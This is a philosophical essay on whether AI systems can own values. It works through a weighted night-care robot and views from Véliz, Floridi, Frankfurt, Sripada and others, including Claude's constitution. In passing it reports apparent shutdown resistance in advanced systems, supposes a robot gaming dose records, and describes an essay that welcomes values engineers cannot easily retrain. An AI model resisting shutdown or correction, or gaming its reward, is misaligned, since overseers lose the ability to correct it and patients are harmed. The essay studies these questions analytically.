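*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) appears to defend the opposite conclusion about systems of this type. It argues that agents pursue goals, and that a moral value also implies a preferred state of the world. On this account, if a model of morality makes a system rank its choices by moral desirability, and the system then reliably upholds fairness, its decision model embodies fairness. The paper aims to show that AI need not be morally neutral. Hunyadi and Johnson could accept this, because a system can embody a value that belongs to someone else, as a speed bump embodies the council's concern for pedestrians.

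### What the design takes as given

Critics also say that the design takes answers to the hard questions for granted. People decide five things before the robot starts work, and the charge is easiest to assess by taking them one at a time.

The first is the list of actions. A nurse might think of a fourth option, coming back in an hour to see whether the patient has woken up. If the modules gave this 7 for health, 8 for rest and 8 for staff time, it would total 7.5 and beat everything else. The robot can't choose it because nobody listed it, yet good judgment is often mostly a matter of thinking of such options.

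The designer also decides what the scores mean. An 8 for health could stand for an 80% chance that the patient takes the dose, or for how much good the dose would do. A score for rest could cover tonight's sleep or the whole week's. Scores are often stand-ins for what people care about. *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) describes a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer and therefore tells it not to make them frown or cry. Such a machine would refuse to vaccinate children unless the programmer had thought to add an exception for vaccines.

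Adding the scores requires a common scale. One popular method rescales each module's scores so that its worst action gets 0 and its best gets 10. On the ward, the score for calling a nurse then falls from 6 to about 5.7 for rest and from 3 to 0 for staff time. With the original weights, waking totals 7.0, calling 6.7 and waiting 5.0. The rescaling, which looks like a harmless change of units, has broken the tie, so the robot wakes the patient.

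The weights are the most obvious human contribution. If the designer moves 0.05 from staff time to rest, the weights become 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. Waking then totals 6.05 and calling totals 6.55, so the robot now calls the nurse.

Finally, the designer could change the combining rule, telling the robot to minimise the largest loss to any module instead of adding. It would measure losses as in W-learning, against the action each module scores highest, but ignore the weights. Under waking, the rest module loses 7 points, because it gets 2 instead of 9, and the others lose nothing. Under waiting, health loses 6. Under calling, rest loses 3 and staff time loses 6. Waiting and calling therefore tie with a largest loss of 6, while waking, a joint winner under addition, comes last with 7.

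| Setting | Wake | Wait | Call | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.4 | Wake or call (tie) |
| Each module's scores stretched to 0–10 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Wake |
| Weights 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 6.05 | 5.5 | 6.55 | Call |
| Smallest largest loss (lower is better) | 7 | 6 | 6 | Wait or call (tie) |

These decisions also interact. Suppose the designer uses the rule about losses and deletes waiting from the list. The rest module's highest score is now the 6 it gives to calling, so waking is a loss of only 4 for rest. Calling is still a loss of 6 for staff time, so the robot wakes the patient. Calling ranked above waking when waiting was on the list, and deleting waiting reversed that order although nothing about either action changed.

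Each of the four settings is defensible. For example, adding counts every module's gains and losses, while the rule about losses protects each module from doing very badly. Nothing inside the program determines which setting is right. The robot could calculate and print all four rows, but it would need another rule to pick one, and somebody would have to write that rule too.

Engineers sometimes admit this. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built what he calls an ethical robot, says on Robohub that the robot has to follow hard-coded rules. The article also reports a philosopher's point that the design presupposes consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an action depends on its results. The night-care robot's design comes close to presupposing it as well. If the patient has asked the staff not to wake her, her request affects the robot's choice only if someone converts it into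 points.

### How much the charge proves

Anyone who uses the robot to explain where values come from has no good answer to this list. The step-by-step argument that such a program chooses included the premise that it ranks results by *its* values, but the five items show that nothing in the design justifies the word "its". To explain how considerations of health and rest come to have authority over anyone, a designer would have to explain the 0.5 and the 0.3, which are exactly what the program takes as input.

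But that alone doesn't show that the robot has no values. A description of how a bank invests may take the bank's money for granted without explaining where it came from, but this doesn't mean the bank has no money. A transplanted kidney came from somebody else's body and now belongs to the patient. Values may be different from kidneys and money, but a critic who thinks so needs a further premise about what it takes to own a value, and that premise doesn't follow from where the numbers came from.

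Several speakers at the IVADO symposium of May 2026 proposed premises that might support this view. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that philosophers expect an agent to be self-directed, and that current AI agents interact and adapt but pursue goals assigned by others. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's contrast between natural beings, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get their purposes from outside. Jeff Sebo, however, cautioned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, since biology and upbringing shape people too. If values that came from outside could not be a person's own, nobody would have values of their own, which is why philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt look instead at whether a person identifies with what moves them.

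The robot does badly by that standard. Suppose a technician raises the weight on rest from 0.3 to 0.35 while the robot is charging, and lowers the weight on staff time by the same amount. The next night the robot calls the nurse, but nothing in it detects that the weights have changed or evaluates whether the old ones were better. A nurse who found that rest now counted for more than it had the day before would want to know why, even if she went along with the change. The robot's failure to detect or evaluate the change is better evidence for the critics than the source of the weights, because it would remain even if nobody had chosen them.

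### Why nothing matters to the machine

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought they couldn't understand ordinary language because a reader needs something of their own at stake to follow what people say and do. Language models have since become fluent without anybody showing that they care about anything, so caring can't be necessary for handling language well, judged by the results. Haugeland may still be right that computers don't care, since a model can explain embarrassment clearly without having anything to be embarrassed about.

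Véliz develops a similar thought into a full argument. She begins with the philosophers' zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. It cries at sad films but feels nothing. Her moral zombies donate to charity or betray others just as people do, but without empathy or guilt. She regards algorithms as partial zombies, because they now make some decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, but have no experiences. She asks whether a moral zombie could be a moral agent. The power to do good or harm can't be enough, because a hurricane does great harm without being an agent.

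Véliz argues that a machine that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, and one of the most common is that something hurts. Understanding that reason requires having felt some pain, though not necessarily the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. If a woman asks a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing, to stop standing on her foot because it is painful, the zombie may move, but it is unclear whether it moved for the reason she gave. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, without wanting to relieve the person's aching arms or knowing what aching is.

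Véliz concludes from this that, for a machine that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance, and that "entities that do not feel cannot value". The night-care robot fits this description well, with three items weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her conclusion also explains why she merges two of Moor's classes. In her view, only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, so every explicit ethical agent would have to be a full one.

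The argument is strongest when the moral reason is somebody's pain, and it is less clear what it proves about other reasons. For example, a man who keeps a promise to a dead friend, even though nobody would find out if he broke it, isn't sparing anyone pain. Véliz can reply that he keeps it because he cares, and that caring is a feeling. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs don't move anyone to act morally without sentiment. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, would say that caring about a promise means being steadily disposed to keep it, plan around it and give things up for it. On that account, a machine could care without feeling anything. The disagreement about the robot then depends on what caring is, and Véliz's examples mainly persuade people who already think caring is a feeling.

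She also relies on what algorithms can't do. She wrote in 2021 that you can't persuade an algorithm, only program it. A killer robot can't turn pacifist after thinking about its victims. American for-profit colleges use algorithms to look for likely customers in the poorest postal codes, among people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Those algorithms don't wonder whether it is right to prey on such people, and they can't resign.

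This part of her case has aged, because users of current language models often change a model's answer by giving it an argument, and models sometimes decline a task, citing ethical grounds. But Véliz says that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable mainly because they lack sentience, so she could regard such a refusal as further zombie behaviour. That protects her conclusion from counterexamples but also makes it very hard to check. She concedes that she can't prove that an algorithm, or a rock, feels nothing, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise. That seems fair for the night-care robot, which does a few multiplications and additions, but less so for a system whose workings nobody fully understands.

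Véliz considers the reply that a machine which behaves exactly like a moral agent is one. She doubts that engineers will ever build such a machine, because she thinks morality is more a skill than a set of rules. Her more important worry, which also appears in the critique of List, is that people will shift blame onto machines, even though locking a robot in a cell would punish nobody. This worry is a good reason to be careful about how we describe machines, but it isn't evidence about what they are, because a belief can have bad effects and still be true.

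Véliz has a better response to those who expect more intelligent machines to start caring. Almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which researchers call the orthogonality thesis. She adds that psychopaths often have normal or high intelligence. And if a chess program came to think chess frivolous, and could depart from its programming, it could at least switch itself off in protest.

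*When Doctors and AI Interact* agrees with Véliz and adds that a machine without consciousness also lacks the "feeling of freedom", a person's awareness of being able to decide. This feeling lets people regard a decision as their own and accept responsibility for it. A machine without consciousness can't regard anything as its own, however independently it operates. If owning a value means being aware of it as one's own, then such a machine has no values of its own.

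### Having a life to lose

Feeling may not be the only thing that can make outcomes matter to something. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must meet three conditions. The first is individuality, which means that the system produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings, as a cell builds its own membrane. The second is asymmetry. The system must actively cause at least some of its exchanges with the environment, which a leaf blown by the wind does not do. The third is normativity. The system must regulate its activity by norms that come from its own need to keep going. A tremor can meet the second condition because it comes from the body, but it fails the third because it serves no purpose.

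A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. If it regulates its swimming badly, it starves, so it has a standard of success that no observer had to invent. The night-care robot meets the second condition fairly well, since it initiates actions on the ward. But its manufacturer set the boundary between the robot and the ward, and its scores are norms imposed from outside.

A designer might try to fix this by adding a module that sends the robot to its charger when the battery runs low. The robot would then look after itself, in a way, but running out of power doesn't harm it. It stands in the corridor until someone plugs it in, whereas a bacterium that doesn't find food breaks down and ceases to exist. The norm against running out of power is therefore the hospital's, not the robot's own.

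At the IVADO symposium, Barandiaran applied the same conditions to large language models and suggested that current AI is "intelligence without agency". The models have remarkable linguistic abilities but no self-maintaining organisation for which some outcomes matter. Clémence Bergerot applied almost the same three conditions to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. She found that it meets all three in a rudimentary form, although designers specify the reward and the program's architecture defines its identity. She concluded that such systems have agency to some degree.

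Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, combines this argument with the argument from origin. In his view, a system that doesn't produce and maintain itself can only have its programmers' goals, because a goal of its own would have to serve its own existence. He also holds that such a system can't care about anything, including whether it works well. If somebody ordered Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to improve its game by taking over the internet, the result might be a catastrophe, but Bruiger says a human would have made the insane decision.

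Bruiger's version goes too far in making self-preservation the single final goal of every agent. A hunger striker puts a political cause above her own survival, and people still count the cause among her values. Bruiger accepts that people pursue goals that conflict with their goal as organisms, but he says their embodied existence still strongly motivates them. That is true, and it shows that human values grew out of the needs of living bodies, but it leaves open whether values could arise in another way.

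He also expected that a machine that doesn't maintain itself wouldn't act to preserve itself unless told to. By May 2026 the symposium's audience was asking about apparent resistance to shutdown in advanced systems. Some participants thought it might indicate an emerging form of agency, while others answered that behaviour alone doesn't justify talk of genuine desires.

Barandiaran and his colleagues agree with Véliz about the robot, but they would disagree about other cases. They count a bacterium as an agent, though few people would say that it feels anything, and on Véliz's account it values nothing unless it feels something. A computer that could suffer but did nothing to keep itself in existence would have something at stake on her account but would not be an agent on theirs. So "nothing matters to the machine" can mean that it has no feelings or that it has no life to lose. Both are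 true of the night-care robot, so it is an easy case for either account.

### Agency without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts much of what the critics say about machines and minds, yet he calls some machines agents. He and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for what they called "mind-less morality". *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises their reasoning:

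1. A program can be interactive (it acts on its environment and the environment acts on it), autonomous (it can change its own state) and adaptive (it can change the rules by which its state changes).
2. Together these three features make something an agent.
3. A moral agent is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil.
4. Some programs have all three features and can cause good or evil, so they are moral agents.

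Whether the first step holds depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to track. The night-care robot interacts with the ward, and it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense because its internal clock can start the procedure without anyone pressing a button. But its rules never change, so it isn't adaptive and fails to meet even their undemanding standard. If it adjusted its weights after each night's complaints, an observer who tracked only its behavior would see an adaptive agent, while an engineer who could also see the formula for the adjustments might see one fixed rule.

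Véliz objects that autonomy in this thin sense proves nothing, since a tornado also operates without human help. Her deeper disagreement is with how Floridi and Sanders treat accountability. They hold an agent accountable for whatever good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentions. On their view, a program could be accountable for a harm without being blamed for it. Véliz thinks accountability can't be separated from blame, because to identify something as a moral agent is to regard it as a proper target of praise and blame. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* criticizes accounts like Floridi and Sanders's for replacing the accepted meanings of agency and responsibility with narrower ones without arguing that anyone should adopt them.

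Floridi and Sanders give a practical reason for their definition. Some harms come from many people and programs acting together, with no single person as their source. They think that if only humans can be moral agents, we will be slow to develop ideas of shared and distributed responsibility for such harms. A hospital in which three contractors' systems jointly delay a dose may well need such ideas. But a concept built to trace harm to its source has no bearing on whether that source values anything.

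Floridi later described large language models as agency without intelligence, while Barandiaran describes current AI as intelligence without agency. Their views are closer than these phrases suggest, because both are describing software that does a great deal but has no demonstrated inner life. Floridi withholds the word "intelligence" because the software doesn't understand, and Barandiaran withholds "agency" because it has nothing to lose. Floridi's account therefore challenges the claim that agency requires a mind, but it doesn't support the claim that the robot has values of its own.

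At the symposium, Sebo proposed distinguishing three forms of agency instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting to the environment, which is close to Floridi's conception. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency also requires the ability to assess oneself and revise one's beliefs and desires in response to reasons. The night-care robot lacks this ability under every setting in the table, because someone else has to make every change to its weights.

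## The view that learning and self-revision make values a system's own

The hospital could let the night-care robot adjust its own weights. Suppose each complaint about broken sleep moves 0.01 of weight from staff time to rest, and each complaint from a nurse who had to leave other work moves 0.01 back. Two robots with identical code go to two wards. On the first ward, complaints about sleep outnumber the nurses' complaints by five over a month. Rest ends at 0.35 and staff time at 0.15, so the robot calls the nurse. On the second ward, the nurses' complaints outnumber those about sleep by five, and both weights end at 0.25. Waking the patient then scores 6.75, calling the nurse 6.25 and waiting 5.5, so this robot wakes the patient.

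No one set either robot's weights by hand. The robots started alike and now differ because they worked on different wards, as two nurses who trained together might differ after ten years in different hospitals. Some writers think a machine could acquire values of its own in roughly this way. They hold that ownership depends on a system's history, especially on how far it has revised its own values, so who wrote the original program matters little.

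The complaint rule is too crude to support this view by itself. The patients and nurses who complained set the new weights, and the robot only counted their complaints. A defender of the view needs an example in which the machine contributes more to the change in its weights.

### Learning from results

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin defends part of this view, that some kinds of learning produce agents. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program sees many inputs paired with the correct outputs. By the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, both methods produce agents, because both produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs. Butlin thinks only reinforcement learning does, because only it is sensitive to what an output brings about. A robot that trains on a thousand records of nurses' decisions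 learns to match the records. If it instead tries things and earns points when patients do well, it learns what works and may find something no nurse has tried.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that these systems can act for reasons, or do something that may reasonably be called that, if they use a model of their environment to search ahead, as McCarthy's chess program does.

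Neither claim settles whether the goal is the system's own, because people decided what earns points. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton note that it improved as its developers removed human input, and that it developed an elaborate way of evaluating positions that led it to entirely new moves. In a sense, that evaluation is AlphaZero's own work, but nothing in its training could have led it to prefer an elegant draw to a win.

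Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some of them. Humans still specify most of the end goals of current AI agents, which choose only their plans and sub-goals. Chai and Railton don't think this limit is essential to agency, since people and other animals also form and change their end goals. An agent with fixed responses copes badly when its circumstances change, so there is a practical reason to build machines that can form and change their end goals too.

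### A design for changing one's own ends

*Free agents*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, outlines a three-part design for a machine intended to think independently. Its author agrees with Hunyadi that a machine running somebody else's moral code only executes that code.

The first part is a model of the world, which the agent learns by exploring. You can picture it as points joined by arrows. Each point is a state of the world, such as "patient asleep, dose due", and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The second part is an evaluation function f, which gives every state a number. The agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the first version of f, just as evolution made babies find some experiences pleasant and others unpleasant.

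The third part is a set of "mental actions", which change only a private workspace. One might copy data about the current state into the workspace, another might alter that data, and another might compare it with something in memory. The agent has to learn what each action does by trying it, as a child learns to control mental images. Combined in the right order, these actions can compute anything a computer can. Sometimes the agent stops moving and performs only mental actions, which can produce a new f.

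This agent's reasoning can affect what it pursues as well as how, whereas AlphaZero's calculations affect only how it wins. The author compares the agent with a philosopher who lives differently after studying ethics, and with a believer who loses her faith and no longer values prayer. This freedom is freedom of thought, so a chatbot that can answer only yes or no might count as free. The design does not guarantee that the agent will use this freedom. In a world so simple that reasoning brought no advantage, it would never learn to reason and would keep the evaluation it started with.

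To show that the process isn't mysterious, the essay builds a simpler robot out of automatic parts. Programmers give it rules for action, such as ducking when something flies at its head, and, for fun, rules about what to believe. Once it has seen yellow, it will believe that yellow is the most important colour and that it should always take the yellower of two otherwise identical options. At first this belief is stored in memory but doesn't affect what the robot does. But the robot also has a monitor that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When the monitor finds a conflict, it stores an action that fits the beliefs better, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation comes up, and then overwrites the old rule. After many poor choices of outfit, the robot puts on yellow shoes for New Year's Eve, although its original rules would have chosen red.

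The robot now acts on its beliefs about value, but the programmers chose those too. The author finally replaces the rule about yellow with conclusions that the agent reaches by its own learned reasoning, so nobody wrote the belief. Somebody still wrote the monitor, however, and the author grants that an agent with such a mechanism may not be entirely free.

One objection is that a conclusion about value might not change the evaluation at all. The agent might work out that suffering is bad in the way it works out that Paris is in France, and carry on as before. The essay's simplest answer is to assume that beliefs about value are, by definition, the ones that make the agent update f, but the essay admits that this takes for granted what the objection says is missing. The other answer keeps the monitor and gives the agent a further belief, that it is more reasonable to act in line with its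 values than against them, so that it has little incentive to remove the monitor. This answer is more informative, but it raises the question of where the further belief gets its force. In a 2025 note, the author says that the toy model leaves many details open.

One reader of the essay raised another objection, asking how a free agent differs from any program that maximises a utility function, except that its future is harder to predict. The reader argued that letting the program rewrite the function only replaces the problem of finding a safe function with that of finding a safe process for learning one. The author answered that a single fixed function, or the laws of physics, could describe the whole process, but that it may be more useful to think of the values as changing. That may well be so, but a useful description doesn't make the agent free, which is what the reader had asked about.

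Another reader thought the author had paid too little attention to the starting evaluation. He recalled stories of people trying to teach sociopaths to care about others, only for the sociopaths to use their better understanding of ordinary values to manipulate people. An agent whose first f gave no weight to others might reason just as well and do the same. The author expects agents with different starting points to converge to some extent, but doesn't know how much and wants experiments. If they don't converge, the designer's choice of the first f largely determines the final f too.

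A further comment pointed out that human history is poor evidence of convergence because people copy one another, as they have with jeans and Coca-Cola. In the legend of the Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, some seventy scholars worked in isolation and produced matching translations. Their agreement would mean little if they had been able to copy one another.

### Rewriting the function that chooses

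*Explaining Volition Without Resorting to Free Will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats "free will" as a fake explanation, like answering "energy" when someone asks what makes a bicycle move. It describes choosing as just following a function from information to actions, so a computer makes a choice when it decides which task to run next. People differ from the computer because they modify their own choice functions, while somebody else programmed the computer's. A bad result leads a person to choose differently, and a clever enough person also notices that their way of learning from bad results could be better. Eventually the function is mostly the product of its own modifications, and the author thinks it then makes sense to call it responsible for its choices.

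"Mostly" is hard to measure. On the first ward, the weight on rest rose from 0.3 to 0.35, so by one count the designer still supplied six sevenths of it. By another count the designer supplied all of it, because the robot made each change by following the designer's rule.

A reader offered the counterexample of a PID controller that tunes itself. PID controllers, which are common in industry, correct an error according to its present size, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing, and three adjustable numbers set how much each of these counts. The reader imagined one that adjusts these numbers until it can balance an upside-down pendulum, and asked whether it has volition, since it seems to fit the definition. The author replied that it chooses which way to push, and that it owns its choices more than a controller tuned by hand but less than a human does, because people can change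 how they learn and it can't change its tuning algorithm.

The reply is consistent and ranks the robots sensibly. The original night-care robot comes at the bottom, the complaint-driven one is about level with the controller, and a free agent would come higher. But the reply measures ownership by the depth of the rewriting, which can't be enough. If a program rewrote its own code at random, including the part that does the rewriting, almost nothing of the original might be left after a year, yet few people would say that the program owned the result.

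Another commenter objected that in a deterministic world self-modification is as inevitable as everything else, so it gives nobody the ability to do otherwise. The author takes "could have chosen otherwise" to mean that a different chooser in the same situation would have done something else. No libertarian about free will would accept that definition. But a system's values may be its own even without the ability libertarians require, since a woman who could never have failed to love her children still loves them.

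### Desires about desires

The random program has no attitude to its changes. Such attitudes are central to an account Harry Frankfurt published in 1971. People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires to have certain desires. When someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a will he does not want to have.

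Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton can be clever and can deliberate carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its inclinations is strongest. Frankfurt does not count a wanton as a person, even if it is human.

The night-care robot, the complaint-driven robot and the self-tuning controller are all wantons in Frankfurt's sense. The last two rewrite themselves, but none of the three has a state that amounts to wanting one weight to prevail over another. The unwilling addict is the reverse case, because he has a firm view about what should move him but cannot put it into effect. Self-modification and second-order volition are therefore different, and Frankfurt's account gives a reason to think that second-order volition matters more for ownership. A free agent would come closer to having such volitions, since some of its beliefs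 concern what ought to move it and its monitor acts on them.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, uses Frankfurt's idea as part of a test for whether an AI is a person. An AI person would need to know facts about itself, know that they apply to it, and learn about its own states by introspection. It would also need self-reflection, the ability to evaluate itself as an agent and cause itself to change. Ward found some evidence that language models had the first three abilities. He knew of no evaluations of self-reflection and thought it unclear whether any system at the time had it.

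### Implanted desires

Somebody could install second-order desires too. Suppose the hospital gives the night-care robot a second table, which rates possible sets of weights. Every morning the robot checks whether its weights are the ones rated highest, and restores those if they aren't. This would undo the technician's increase to the weight on rest, made while the robot was charging. But if the technician changes both tables to match, the new weights will pass the check. It is hard to see how the second table makes the weights any more the robot's own, and a third table would be just as easy to edit.

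Philosophers make the same objection with the example of a neurosurgeon who implants in someone both a desire and a wholehearted wish to have it. Frankfurt accepted that this desire would be the person's own, because he thought ownership depends on whether the person now identifies with the desire, however it came about. Others hold that the person must also have acquired a value in the right way for it to be their own.

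*Free agents* describes a case based on the work of the philosopher Alfred Mele. A man grows up in a community called The Dogmatic Cult, which censors every idea it doesn't approve of and shapes how he reasons. He thinks he knows the common fallacies and is immune to them, but he is more closed-minded than a small child. However often he reflects on his values, he reasons the way the cult taught him to. The author attributes this to the indoctrination and the narrow surroundings, and expects a free agent's independence to depend on its training in the same way.

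Making ownership of values depend on history has an odd result for software, because software can be copied. An engineer could copy the weights learned in the first ward into a new robot. The two machines would then contain the same numbers and do the same things, but only one would have acquired its values by learning. A defender can accept this, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from the real thing only in its history. But the defender must then also accept that nobody could tell whether a machine's values were its own by examining the machine.

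Anthropic deliberately and publicly shapes the values of its language model, Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for those values in *Claude's Constitution*, which they say directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses such principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. A spokesperson told the magazine that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways. In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped future models would see the constitution as a sincere attempt to explain these reasons.

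In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues quote the constitution's description of itself as a document that "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". "Expresses" suggests that the values are already Claude's, while "shapes" suggests that Anthropic puts them there. On a historical view, both could be true, as they are of a good upbringing. Mor and colleagues describe the aim as instilling the values Anthropic wants by discussing the rationale for them with Claude. Giving reasons is better than editing a table, but cults also give reasons. A more important difference may be that the man in the cult never heard opposing arguments, whereas a language model's training data contains many arguments against whatever its makers prefer.

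The relevant evidence under Frankfurt's standard is endorsement. A third-party summary of Anthropic's system card, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, reports that the company showed four of its models the full text and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview began with "yes" every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly endorsed the text in only 16% of its responses. One response described the values as feeling "like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing". The summary also raises the problem of circularity, since training on the document could produce both the values and the endorsement, just as the technician changed both tables.

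Chai and Railton have a different complaint about constitutions of this kind, that they are written entirely by humans, for humans. This isn't quite accurate for the 2026 text by Askell and colleagues, which lists "several Claude models" among its authors and is written primarily for Claude. But the credit doesn't show that the models changed anything of substance.

### Who wrote the learning rule?

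Critics can raise the technician's case again for any machine that revises itself. Someone wrote the rule by which it learns, and if it learned to change that rule, someone wrote the rule for changing it. The philosopher Galen Strawson makes a similar argument about people. He argues that to be responsible for what you do because of your desires, you would have to be responsible for the desires, then for whatever led you to have them, and so on.

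Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, thinks that reinforcement learning shows the problem more precisely. The reward function fixes what counts as success, and the agent learns how much future reward each action will lead to. If the reward function favours cheese over grapes, the agent may still go for the grapes by accident, or because it is mistaken about where they are, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. It also can't learn to prefer them, because that would require a standard that ranks grapes higher, and its only standard is the reward function, which ranks cheese higher.

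Sripada considers several possible solutions. Enlarging the agent's world or adding randomness does not change its reward function. A higher-order reward function could choose among lower ones, but someone has to specify the higher one. An agent with a formal goal, such as doing whatever morality requires, might reason its way to giving up deception. But its goal could equally be to do whatever its selfish interests require, and then the same moral reasoning would not lead it to give up deception.

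One suggestion comes from Bayesian statistics. People who start with different probabilities usually end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different goals would too. Sripada replies that this comparison wrongly matches goals with probabilities. Bayesian learners change their probabilities, but the standard of accuracy for judging them stays the same, and the reward function corresponds to that standard.

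He concludes that no agent built this way is truly morally responsible for what it does. But one of his own examples suggests that an agent's values can be its own even without this responsibility. Nobody is born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. A boy enjoys watching athletes and being with his father and friends, and through these he becomes attached to the team. Although his inborn likings were not up to him, his devotion to the Lions is still his own by any ordinary standard, and it would be strange to attribute it to his genes.

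Sripada's premise may also fail for some trained systems. Ward points out that an agent trained by reinforcement may not adopt the reward function as its goal. A robot that earns points when nurses record a dose as taken might end up trying to get doses recorded, whether or not patients take them. Its goal would then differ from the one its designers intended, but acquiring a goal through a flaw in training hardly makes that goal more the robot's own.

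### Evolution and upbringing

Defenders of machine values can reply to the regress that people didn't write the rules by which they acquired their values either. This extends Sebo's point that biology and upbringing shape people too. Sripada applies similar reasoning to responsibility, and accepts that if humans turn out to be reinforcement learners, which he considers an open question, we aren't truly responsible either. Critics who believe that people have values of their own need to find a relevant difference between human upbringing and machine training.

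One possible difference is that Anthropic and the hospital act with intentions, while evolution did not. But parents have intentions too, and a girl whose mother set out to make her love music may really love it. Chai and Railton mention another difference, which is that selection over many generations favoured cooperative dispositions in humans, while AI agents learn from scratch on data that humans produced. That is a good reason to worry about what values a machine will acquire, but it has little to do with whose values they will be.

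Continuing control is a better candidate for the difference between a child's values and a robot's. Parents gradually lose the ability to reshape their children's values, starting early. Chai and Railton cite research showing that children as young as three or four resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. The hospital can reset its robot's weights at any time, however long the robot took to learn them, and the robot will not object. A person who could be reset so easily would also have a weak claim to values of their own.

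Other people shape a person's values too, so being shaped by others doesn't rule out a machine having values of its own. This parity doesn't prove that any machine has them, because a machine must still meet the other requirements for owning its values, which on Véliz's view include the capacity to feel.

*Free agents* expects the design to improve on current systems in terms of control. The agent's values would belong to a web of beliefs that support one another and rest on its experience, so changing them might mean retraining it from scratch. The paper admits that this would be inconvenient for engineers but welcomes it, because it would also hinder people who wanted to misuse the agent. A hospital would face the same difficulty if it found that its robot had reasoned its way to a bad value. Whether further revision would correct the mistake is a separate question.

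## Whether breaking ties and settling hard choices shows a will

With its original weights, the night-care robot gives both waking the patient and calling a nurse a score of 6.4. The scores don't determine which to choose, but the robot still has to act. People face a similar problem when their reasons don't seem to settle a choice between two options. Some philosophers think that how people then choose shows that they have a will, but that the tie-breaking rules in today's machines don't show that the machines have one.

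### Buridan's ass

In a story named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. It starves because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other. Al-Ghazali had earlier described a man facing two equally tempting dates, as Champagne recounts in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015). Al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a power to distinguish between two similar things.

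Ulatowski, in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, reduces the problem to three conditions. The agent can have only one of two things, prefers neither to the other, and would rather have either than nothing. The third condition makes starving a mistake. That condition also holds on the ward, because waiting until morning has a total score of only 5.5.

Descartes called the indifference people feel between tied options "the lowest grade of freedom", since someone who saw clearly what was good would never feel it. Leibniz denied that anyone is ever truly balanced, because perceptions too small to notice always incline the will one way. Champagne replies that however precisely you told a shopper the weights of two soup cans, at some point the weights would match or the shopper would stop caring about the difference.

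Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call what the shopper does *picking*. In their terms, people *choose* when their preferences determine which option they take, and *pick* when they don't prefer any option over the others. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, names their paper as a major influence on his work. Ullmann-Margalit thought picking was pervasive, and that life in a commercial society would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) argues that it seems perfectly rational to take one of two equally good things without a sufficient reason for taking that one.

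Champagne thinks that picking is evidence of a power that the usual theories of rational choice leave out. But the night-care robot can pick too. If its tie-breaking rule is to take the first action on the list, it wakes the patient, and nobody would say that this line of code gives it a will. People's ability to break ties in supermarkets is therefore weak evidence that they have any special power. *The Concept of Picking* describes picking more modestly, as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, which could be almost anything that moves the shopper's hand.

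### A robot with two others to save

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built something close to Buridan's ass. They put small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Only one robot, called A, could detect the hole. The others stood in for people. Twice a second, A's program simulated about 30 possible moves over the next ten seconds and predicted which robots would fall in. If another robot was in danger, the program favoured moves towards it, because that robot would swerve to avoid a collision and so miss the hole.

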